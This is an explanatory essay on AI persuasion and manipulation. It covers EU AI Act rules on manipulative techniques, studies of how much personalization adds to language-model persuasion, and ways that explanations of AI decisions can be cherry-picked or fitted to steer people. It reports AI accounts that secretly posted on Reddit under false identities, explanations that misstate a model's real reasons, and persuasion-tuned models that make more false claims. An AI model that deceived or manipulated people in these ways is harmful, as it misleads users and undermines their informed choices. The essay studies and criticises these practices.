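Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two practices that are relevant to this kind of tailoring. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

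Point (a) applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Either the aim or the effect can be enough, so a company can break the rule without meaning to.

These two bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. The amendment added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

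Point (b) does not list ordinary biases, but point (a) can cover them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. They give the example of personalized manipulation, in which an AI system uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that exploiting vulnerabilities not listed in point (b) can fall under point (a).

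An AI system that used Mara's taste for gambling over debts could therefore fall under Article 5, even though she is neither old nor disabled. If it targeted her because she was poor, point (b) might apply. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a similar example from the guidelines, of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

Regulators would normally ask whether the technique could impair an average member of the group it targets. That test could miss a message built around one person's unusual weakness, so the guidelines let regulators consider the particular individual when manipulation is highly personalized. The guidelines also draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still be misleading because of how a business presents it. They cite a 2024 ruling that the law's "average consumer" may have cognitive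 biases.

The harm threshold excludes much of what people would call exploitation. Financial harm counts, and the guidelines tell regulators to consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant. If a lender's AI used the exploitative wording on 100,000 customers and they lost an average of 250 each, the total loss would be 25 million, but the individual losses might be too small to meet the threshold. Consumer law has a lower threshold, since a practice can be unfair if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision. It would be the more natural basis for a complaint about the hotel's hidden fees.

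Wei and colleagues' chatbot would probably stay below the threshold too, because it argued about everyday opinions. But a recital of the AI Act mentions virtual reality as a technology that gives more control over what people see and hear, so a similar system that sold bad loans might cross the threshold. The Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. A commercial version of the chatbot would probably count as such a system, since it would infer people's states from their heart rate and pupil size. Keeping the sensing secret could then be illegal even if it harmed nobody.

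It is uncertain how strictly regulators will apply Article 5. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, and each case needs its own assessment. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules on enforcement have applied only since 2 August 2026, and in May the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found little practical experience by which to judge the bans. The Commission considered the most harmful "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users, to be covered already.

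Article 5 mostly allows benign nudges, because it doesn't require them to improve a person's judgement. An AI that steers an investor to a profit causes her no significant harm, even if she learns nothing. But good intentions are no defence if the outcome is bad. In one of the guidelines' examples, a chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the company hasn't taken suitable precautions and a user could foreseeably have a heart attack.

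## How much personalization adds to persuasion

In its example of personalized manipulation, the European Commission assumes that personal data can make a message more persuasive. Researchers disagree about how much the data adds, partly because they compare personalized messages with different baselines.

Suppose people who read nothing about a planned bus lane rate their support for it at 40 out of 100 on average. Support averages 44 among people who read a volunteer's leaflet, 45 among those who read a message tailored to someone unlike them, 48 among those who read a good message written for everyone, and 50 among those who read a message tailored to them. A researcher could truthfully report that the tailored message raised support by 10, 6, 5 or 2 points, depending on the comparison group. Only the 2-point gain over the message written for everyone measures how much knowing about the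 reader added.

### Before language models

Some psychologists have argued since the 1950s that the way to change an attitude is to address the motive behind it. A charity might stress networking to volunteers who want to meet people, and benefits to society to those who want to do good. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments on matching messages to motives, with 206,482 participants. Matched messages were more persuasive by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.20). Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of matching, such as by age or by beliefs about risk, had mostly found correlations below 0.10.

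A campaign shouldn't expect to gain that much. The effects were largest when the matched message was compared with one that conflicted with people's motives, which few campaigns would send to everyone. They were also larger when experimenters had created the motive than when they had measured an existing one, and larger when the message matched someone's situation rather than a personal trait. Personality profiles measure existing traits, so a campaign that buys them should expect the smaller effect in both cases.

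The best-known test outside the laboratory is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. They showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million Facebook users, and estimated how extraverted or open to new experiences people were from the pages they had liked. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

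Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the researchers hadn't randomized who saw which advertisement. Facebook's software selected the viewers within each audience, favouring people predicted to respond. Suppose 2% of keen shoppers and 1% of other people click on any make-up advertisement. If half the people shown one version are keen shoppers, compared with only 10% of those shown another, the click rates will be 1.5% and 1.1%. The first version will look 36% better even though the two are equally persuasive.

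### Studies that found a gain

Language models made it easy to write a separate message for each person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a set of studies with 1,788 participants that Matz and colleagues published in 2024 showed that personalized ChatGPT messages have significantly more influence than non-personalized ones.

Most of those studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones, not with generic ones. They tested, for example, whether extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant. The last study did include generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote personalized advertisements for 297 people, based on whichever of three personality traits was most unusual in each person. Participants said how much they would pay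 for what was advertised, but didn't have to buy it. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not significant.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

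The table shows how each condition changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The baseline is a debate between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Had personal data? | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline | – |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
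| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 six personal facts. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the personal data, which raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).

Odds are also easy to mistake for probabilities. If 40% of people would reach some level of agreement after debating a human, the odds are 40 to 60. Increasing those odds by 21.9% raises the probability to about 45%, and increasing them by 81.2% raises it to about 55%. In this example, giving GPT-4 personal data adds about 10 percentage points.

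Later papers often disregard the baseline. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* mentions that the comparison was with a human who had no personal data, but still attributes the whole 81.2% to personalization. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an "81.7% higher chance" of increased agreement without saying what it was compared with, and cites the figure as evidence that personalization is persuasive.

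It isn't clear what GPT-4 did with the data. Salvi and colleagues found that features such as pronoun use, readability and analytical language were much the same in GPT-4's arguments with and without personalization. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't. People were defending an assigned side, so in every condition except personalized GPT-4 they tended to move further towards that side.

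The result also can't be pooled with most other tests of AI persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans across 12 comparisons from seven studies. Only one of those comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues, involved personalization.

### Studies that found little or nothing

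Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), by contrast, found that microtargeted messages were no more persuasive than broadly written ones when each person received a single message, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's demographic and political characteristics, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

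To see what tailoring had changed, Argyle and colleagues also converted each message into coordinates that place similar texts close together. The full tailored messages formed a separate cluster from the generic ones, but one-sentence summaries of the main arguments in both kinds of message overlapped heavily. GPT-4 was apparently giving everyone much the same argument in different words.

The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they don't rule out a smaller benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and others later ran a study large enough to detect one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, it tested how well 19 language models could persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

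The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the second, they trained the model on past conversations labelled with that information and nine facts about the person, such as age, ideology and party. In the third, they used a separate model, trained on the same kind of data, to choose the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person from at least 12 options.

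Conversations without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points relative to a control group. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% more. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalization helps, but that other things matter more.

A basic instruction to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points, an increase of 27%, while instructions to use moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Post-training, which is additional training of an existing model, raised persuasion by up to 51%.

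The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, versus 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and personalization would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

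People were more likely persuaded by the large number of specific claims than by the false ones in particular. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models pushed to produce more claims may simply get more wrong. Whatever the cause, someone who wanted the most persuasive system and didn't care about truth would end up with a less truthful one.

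### Donations and advertisements in 2026

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) studied what people did with money, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. Participants received a 10-cent bonus and could share it among six cancer charities after reading a short social-media post for each. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

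In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts did worst. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per post. Since the bonus was fixed, some of the gain may have been money moved from one charity to another, without raising the total.

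People's ratings didn't show the same pattern. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94, and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. Ratings of human-written posts didn't differ significantly by whom the posts were written for, perhaps because the human writers adapted them less noticeably.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms for a travel article and targeted women, men, young adults and older adults in the United Kingdom separately. For each group, language models wrote one advertisement for a broad audience and three personalized ones, which adapted the tone, introduced themes associated with the group, or stressed parts of the article that the group was likely to care about.

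None of the three strategies significantly raised the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advertisement. Adapting the tone lowered engagement among older adults, from 19% with the broad version to 14%. Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, so the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. It also measured engagement, which can include comments from people who dislike the advertisement.

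In a survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often said they preferred the broad version, but no version did significantly better with them in the live test. Older adults thought that people like them would be most attracted to the version with the adapted tone, the one that backfired.

El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge the problem that Eckles and his co-authors had raised about Facebook. Meta's testing tool puts users into separate groups, but its software still decides which members of each group see the advertisement. To measure the effect of this selection, El Fraihi and colleagues ran another experiment in which they left the audience open to all adults and changed only the text. Men made up 62.7% of viewers when the advertisement had no text, but 54.4% when it had text whose tone a model had adapted for women. Adapting the tone for older adults reduced the share of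 viewers aged 55 and over from 14.1% to 8.1%. So a personalized advertisement can get a different response because different people see it, and tailoring it to a group may make it less likely to reach that group.

### The Reddit experiment

Participants in most of these studies knew that researchers were observing them. A University of Zurich team avoided this by experimenting, without telling users, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

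From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run with AI replied to 1,061 posts. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*, describes three kinds of reply. For generic replies, language models were given only the post. For personalized replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For every reply, the system drafted 16 candidates, a language model picked the best one, and a researcher reviewed it before it was posted.

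| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users' replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI replies did far better than the human baseline, but that baseline includes every direct reply on the forum, however careless. The inferred traits added about one percentage point. If the posts were split evenly, each condition had about 160, and the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of 9 or 10. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because the posts were later deleted, which could have distorted the comparison if the replies affected whether people deleted their posts.

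The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers had told them about it only after it ended. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had also claimed false identities, including those of a sexual-assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators answered that others had studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. A university ethics committee had approved the study, but the university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team decided not to publish the results formally.

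The researchers had a point about realism, since paid volunteers may change their answers to please the experimenter. But consent also matters for things a volunteer would rarely face, such as having a stranger's software guess their ethnicity from old comments to win an argument with them. People on the forum had invited attempts to change their minds, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to this kind of attempt.

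### Why the results differ

The table compares personalized messages with generic ones in each study that tested both.

| Study | What the sender knew | Format | Gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | One personality trait | Advertisement | $117 for a trip to Rome; not significant for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Debate | About 49% higher odds |
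| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political characteristics | Single message | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, in some versions with nine other facts | Conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | Short post | None in one experiment; 2.6% of the bonus in the other |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Sex or age | Advertisement | None detected |
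| *Can AI Change Your View* | Five inferred traits | Reply to a post | 1 percentage point, not significant |

Much of the apparent disagreement among these results comes from studies that compared personalized messages with something other than a generic message. In Caffier and colleagues' ratings, for example, GPT-4.5's personalized posts scored 0.38 points higher than its falsely personalized ones but 0.01 points lower than its generic ones. Without the generic posts, the study would have appeared to show a clear benefit from matching, when the main effect was that mismatching put readers off.

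Another possible explanation is that demographic facts are too crude. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points to the argument that effective personalization needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values. That may be true of some products, as the trip to Rome suggests. But Hackenburg and colleagues' models had information about what each person thought about the issue and why, which is more relevant to a political argument than Salvi and colleagues' six facts. This information made the models very little more persuasive.

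None of these studies tested a system that had collected information about someone for months. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving an AI access to earlier chats made people see it more as a friend than as a tool. People may accept things from a friend that they would question in an advertisement. But warmth doesn't guarantee persuasion. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they donated. Wei and colleagues also tested hidden sensing, which would give a system another kind of profile.

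Conversation seems to matter more than the profile, at least in the largest study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for their six-turn conversations.

"Generic" is also harder to define in a conversation, because a reply can be tailored to someone without using a profile of them. If someone tells a chatbot that a bus lane would hurt their shop, even a chatbot with no profile can answer that objection. The generic replies on Reddit also responded to what the poster had written. These studies therefore measure what a profile adds to a message that already responds to the person, which may be much less than the effect of responding at all.

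How much personalization adds also depends on the quality of the generic message, because a mediocre message leaves more room for improvement than one that already moves people by 8.5 points. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal data it had no detectable advantage over human debaters.

How much tailoring can add also depends on how differently people respond to the same arguments. Suppose argument A moves city residents by 9 points and rural residents by 7, while argument B moves both by 8. If the two groups are equally large, either argument moves people by 8 points on average. Sending A to city residents and B to rural residents raises the average only to 8.5. But if A moves city residents by 12 points and rural residents by 4, and B moves city residents by 4 and rural residents by 12, the same targeting raises the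 average from 8 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as a sign that political messages are more like the first case.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates in each condition, and their comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 (P = 0.04) is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to slightly more than double the odds. The much larger study is a better guide to the effect of adding a profile to a competent political message, and it found a gain of around half a point out of 100. There is less evidence about commercial advertising, and the results vary more between products.

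### Small averages and the ethics of targeting

The average effect can be small even if personalization has a large effect on a few people. If it moved one person in 20 by 8.6 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43 points. In the prosecutor example, too, the whole gain from tailoring came from the lenient judges.

These experiments fitted political arguments, advertisements and charity appeals to people's backgrounds, personalities or opinions. They also didn't test the kind of tailoring that seems most troubling, which is finding people who rarely complain and hiding a right from them, as Mara's lender did. A null result on immigration messages therefore doesn't show that a letter like the lender's wouldn't work, though these results are a reason not to assume that it would.

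Small effects can also add up. If a lender refuses a million applicants and its tailored letters discourage one in 200 from asking for a review, 5,000 people lose a chance to correct a mistake. The letter probably made no difference to any given applicant, so an individual would find it very hard to prove harm.

Whether it was wrong to send the letter depends only partly on how much effect the tailoring has. If Mara ignores the wording and asks for a review anyway, the lender hasn't harmed her, but it still tried to exploit a weakness. People judge a failed lie similarly. The size of the effect matters more for deciding how much harm a practice does and how much effort regulators should devote to it.

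A large effect isn't evidence of wrongdoing either, because a message could change everyone's mind just by stating a fact they hadn't known. Nadine Montgomery's doctor expected that telling her about the risk to her baby would change her decision, and the court held that the doctor should have told her. A message could also be deceptive without changing anyone's mind.

The results weaken the idea that personal data is the main source of danger in AI persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the instruction that most increased persuasion was to use facts and evidence, and it worked without any information about the listener. It also led the most persuasive models to make more false claims. A law that restricted only the use of personal data would not affect this method.

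## Explanations of decisions fitted to the person who receives them

Mara could qualify for her loan by cutting her debt payments by 180 a month, by earning 450 more, or by a mix such as cutting 90 and earning 225 more. Each option would meet the 40% limit, so the lender can truthfully name any of them in her letter.

The choice can cost her money. Say one of her debts has 20 payments of 400 left, or 8,000 in total. A lender that tells her to cut her debt payments by 180 can offer to replace that debt with its own loan of 48 payments of 220. She would then be at exactly 40%, but would pay 10,560 instead of 8,000. If the lender told her to earn 450 more, she might ask her employer for extra shifts, and the lender would have nothing to sell her.

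A friend who knew Mara's circumstances would also stress one route over the other. Extra shifts may be easy to get if her employer is short of staff, but she may be unable to work them if she is caring for a sick parent.

### Choosing which change to mention

In computer science, a counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have reversed a decision. Programs that generate these explanations usually look for the smallest sufficient change, so someone has to decide how to compare changes in different units. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender might treat $5,000 of annual income as equal to a year in the same job, while a competitor with different data might use $10,000.

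Suppose an applicant would get the loan with either $7,500 more income or one more year in her job. On the first lender's scale, the extra income equals a year and a half in the job, so the extra year is the smaller change. On the competitor's scale, the extra income equals only nine months, so the competitor would tell her to earn more. Neither scale measures how hard each change would be for her.

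Advice to earn more can also backfire. The applicant may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment. If the lender's model gives higher scores for longer employment, the lender may refuse her again. She could have avoided this if she had known that her years in the old job counted in her favour, but short explanations of refusals tend to leave out what an applicant should keep the same.

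The lender also chooses which outcome to explain. Say customers just within the 40% limit pay 15% interest, and those at 35% or below pay 9%. Mara needs to cut her payments by 180 to get the expensive loan and by 330 to get the cheap one. If her letter mentions only the 180 cut, she may never learn that the cheap loan exists. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose whichever interest rate is likely to bring it the most profit.

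The lender would need to know about Mara's health, family and plans to pick the most useful explanation for her. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to help her make her own choices. People tell their lawyers private things to get better advice, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest and a lender generally doesn't.

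The lender could instead give Mara several routes and let her choose. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) argued that a varied set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. Companies may resist because they want to keep their models secret, and an applicant who sees enough counterfactuals can start to work out the model. Secrecy is a poor excuse for Mara's lender, since its letter already gives the 40% limit.

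### When methods disagree

Anyone can work out all the routes when there is a single rule, but different methods of explaining a complicated model's decision often give different answers. Researchers call this the disagreement problem.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives an example from Australian credit data. Ten programs each searched for a counterfactual explanation, a set of changes that would have won approval for one refused applicant. One program found none. Another changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another only the entry for other investments. A fourth changed all 14 entries in the file, including the applicant's sex. A lender could include any of the 14 in its explanation by switching between programs. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and colleagues, 2022)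 reports more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset.

Goethals and colleagues, drawing on Bordt's work, say that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision. More careful research therefore may not reveal which explanation is the real one. Methods that score each input's contribution have the same problem, because each method rests on its own assumptions about how to divide credit among the inputs.

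American credit law shows how much can depend on such assumptions. A lender that turns someone down must give the actual principal reasons, usually no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official interpretation suggests that the lender can find these by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average applicant or those who only just passed.

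Consider a lender that gives points for low debt and for time in a job:

| | Points for low debt | Points for time in job |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 28 | 26 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 32 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 8 points short on debt and 14 short on time in her job, so the main reason is her time in the job. The main reason changes to debt if she is compared with those who only just passed, because she is then 12 points short on debt and 6 short on time in her job. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

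For a model like this, requiring a faithful explanation rules out invented reasons, but it still leaves the lender a wide choice.

### Choosing to suit the explainer

Choosing which explanation to give is harmless when both sides want the same thing. Engineers looking for faults in their own company's model, for example, can benefit from seeing many explanations. But when a refused applicant suspects discrimination, the lender may prefer whichever explanation doesn't mention sex or race.

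Goethals and colleagues list other motives, including avoiding blame, spreading a political view and selling something. They also describe tailoring that would be hard to detect from the decisions alone. A company tells rejected applicants it wants as customers to ask for a slightly smaller loan, and tells others to double their income. The model may treat both groups equally and every explanation may be correct, but only the first group learns a practical way to succeed next time.

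*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks highest by the provider's own criterion. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender prefers explanations that change the fewest details, and the best one changes two: she would have got the loan if she earned €28,000 and were a man. To hide the role of gender, the lender could cherry-pick an explanation with three changes, telling her that she would have got the loan if she were 31, earned €26,000 and had a permanent job.

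The lender can hide what it did by announcing a different criterion afterwards. If it puts all the changes on a common scale and measures the total distance, the explanation without gender comes to 1.025 and the one with gender to 1.044, so the explanation it wanted to give now ranks first. Both criteria are reasonable, but the lender chose between them after seeing the results.

Hinns and colleagues also simulated an audit using census data. A provider claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationships. An auditor with the provider's code and stated criterion would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. In the first 100, the auditor would have found 8 explanations that weren't the best available. Someone who could see only the explanations would have had almost no chance of catching the provider.

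Looking for low-quality explanations doesn't work well either. The researchers paired 100 runs that avoided sensitive features with 100 that could use any feature. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, because the program stops at the first answer it finds and the restriction happened to prevent some pointless changes.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, the criterion and the random settings in advance, preferably through an industry-wide standard. This would also stop a well-meaning lender from choosing the most useful explanation for each customer. Letting customers supply the preferences could keep some of that benefit. If Mara said she couldn't work more hours, the standard procedure could leave income out of her explanation.

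People don't seem to be good at noticing when an explanation is self-serving. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose a route from a map that showed the travel times. An AI agent then recommended a route that was typically slower, and people chose again. One agent compared its route only with even slower ones. Another gave a long, truthful but useless lecture about topography and traffic signals. Each changed people's minds over 43% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent that flattered them and 10.7% for one that listed the routes by speed and made a bad recommendation without explaining it.

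Masters and colleagues also asked people which agent, if any, they would install in their car. Forty percent chose the lecturer, and 38% chose the agent that made selective comparisons. None of the agents tailored its explanation to the individual, so the study shows only how appealing a poor explanation can be without tailoring.

### Showing people their own criteria

In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026), Yang, Kagawa and Baba tested explanations adjusted to match each person's way of deciding. The 167 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. They first made some predictions alone, which let the researchers estimate each person's criteria. In each of 50 further trials, they made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and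 then gave a final answer.

The AI's predictions were always its real ones, but the researchers blended its criteria with the user's:

weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × user's weight

Suppose the AI's income prediction depends 60% on education, 30% on working hours and 10% on age, and a user relies 10% on education, 30% on hours and 60% on age. If α is 0, the user sees the AI's real weights. If α is 0.75, the explanation gives education 22.5%, hours 30% and age 47.5%, so the user will think the AI relied most on age. If α is 1, the user sees their own criteria presented as the AI's. Whenever α is above 0, this system misreports its reasons, unlike a lender that chooses between two true statements about Mara's debts.

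Each person saw ten trials at each of five values of α, without knowing about the adjustment. In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when it was 0. The same was true in the dating task, where agreement also rose at 0.25, so a small adjustment could be enough. The predictions hadn't changed, so the explanations must have caused the increase. Yang and colleagues also found that the adjustment made participants more alike in how susceptible they were.

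In the recidivism task, agreement didn't change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied. They may have been more careful because a mistake about a defendant seemed serious. The extra trust could still matter if it made them less careful later, which the experiment didn't test.

Yang and colleagues then revealed the adjustment and asked what people thought of it. For high-stakes use, 71.8% objected to it, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said disclosure should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept the adjustment in the dating task but still expected disclosure. These answers don't show whether disclosure would have protected them.

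A company that looked only at the satisfaction scores for recidivism would have thought the adjusted explanations were an improvement. It would not have known that most users would object once they learned what it had done.

The agreement results don't show whether people's income predictions got worse, which depends on how often the AI was right when it changed their minds.

### Working backwards from the desired decision

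Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built explanations around the decisions they wanted people to make. They first recorded how 272 people responded to an AI's recommendations and explanations in one of four tasks, which were predicting income, predicting reoffending, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. Each explanation used scores to show how strongly different features or words counted for or against the AI's answer. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network on this data, and it predicted people's decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy.

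They then started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The only constraint was that the scores' total had to support the AI's real recommendation. For example, if the AI predicts that a woman has a high income, the real scores might be +0.6 for education, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age, a total of +0.7. Someone who wants people to reject this prediction could instead show +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, a total of +0.1, which still supports the prediction but makes the case for it look weak.

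In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, they steered people towards high estimates for men and low ones for women. They measured unfairness by comparing people's error rates for the two groups. If people wrongly predict a high income for 30% of low-earning men and 10% of low-earning women, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The altered explanations significantly increased unfairness compared with standard ones, in false positives for income and reoffending and in false negatives for biased text. The evidence of an increase was weaker for toxic text.

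In another experiment, the researchers tried to help people by steering them towards the answer that a separate method had reached by combining human judgement with the AI's prediction. This significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic text task, where people with standard explanations already got more than 80% right.

In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as highly as the standard ones for transparency, usefulness, satisfaction and trust. Li and Yin conclude from these ratings that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. Small differences could have gone undetected, but ratings like these would clearly be a poor way to detect altered explanations.

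Li and Yin used one network for everyone in a task, so they exploited typical reactions rather than a particular person's. A separate network for each user might steer people more effectively, but it would need far more data about each of them.

The helpful explanations were no more faithful than the harmful ones. Both were persuasive in Herman's sense, because they sacrificed accuracy about the model to get a response from the user. A loan officer who saw the helpful version might make better decisions but learn false lessons about what predicts a default, and then apply them when the AI wasn't available.

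### Explanations people like

Tintarev and Masthoff measured how much people's ratings of an item changed after they tried it, ignoring whether the ratings rose or fell. Otherwise, someone who overrated one film by three points and underrated another by three would have an average error of zero.

In the camera experiment, 47 people rated how much they would like different cameras. One group always read about the type of camera, the brand and the price. A second group read about the three features each person had said were most important, such as price, brand and zoom. A third group saw a chart of review scores. Participants "tried" a camera by reading its Amazon reviews.

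The table shows the results for this experiment and three others with films. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, and smaller gaps are better.

| Experiment | Liking: same features for everyone | Liking: personalized | Gap: same features for everyone | Gap: personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first experiment (reviews read) | 2.50 | 3.09 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
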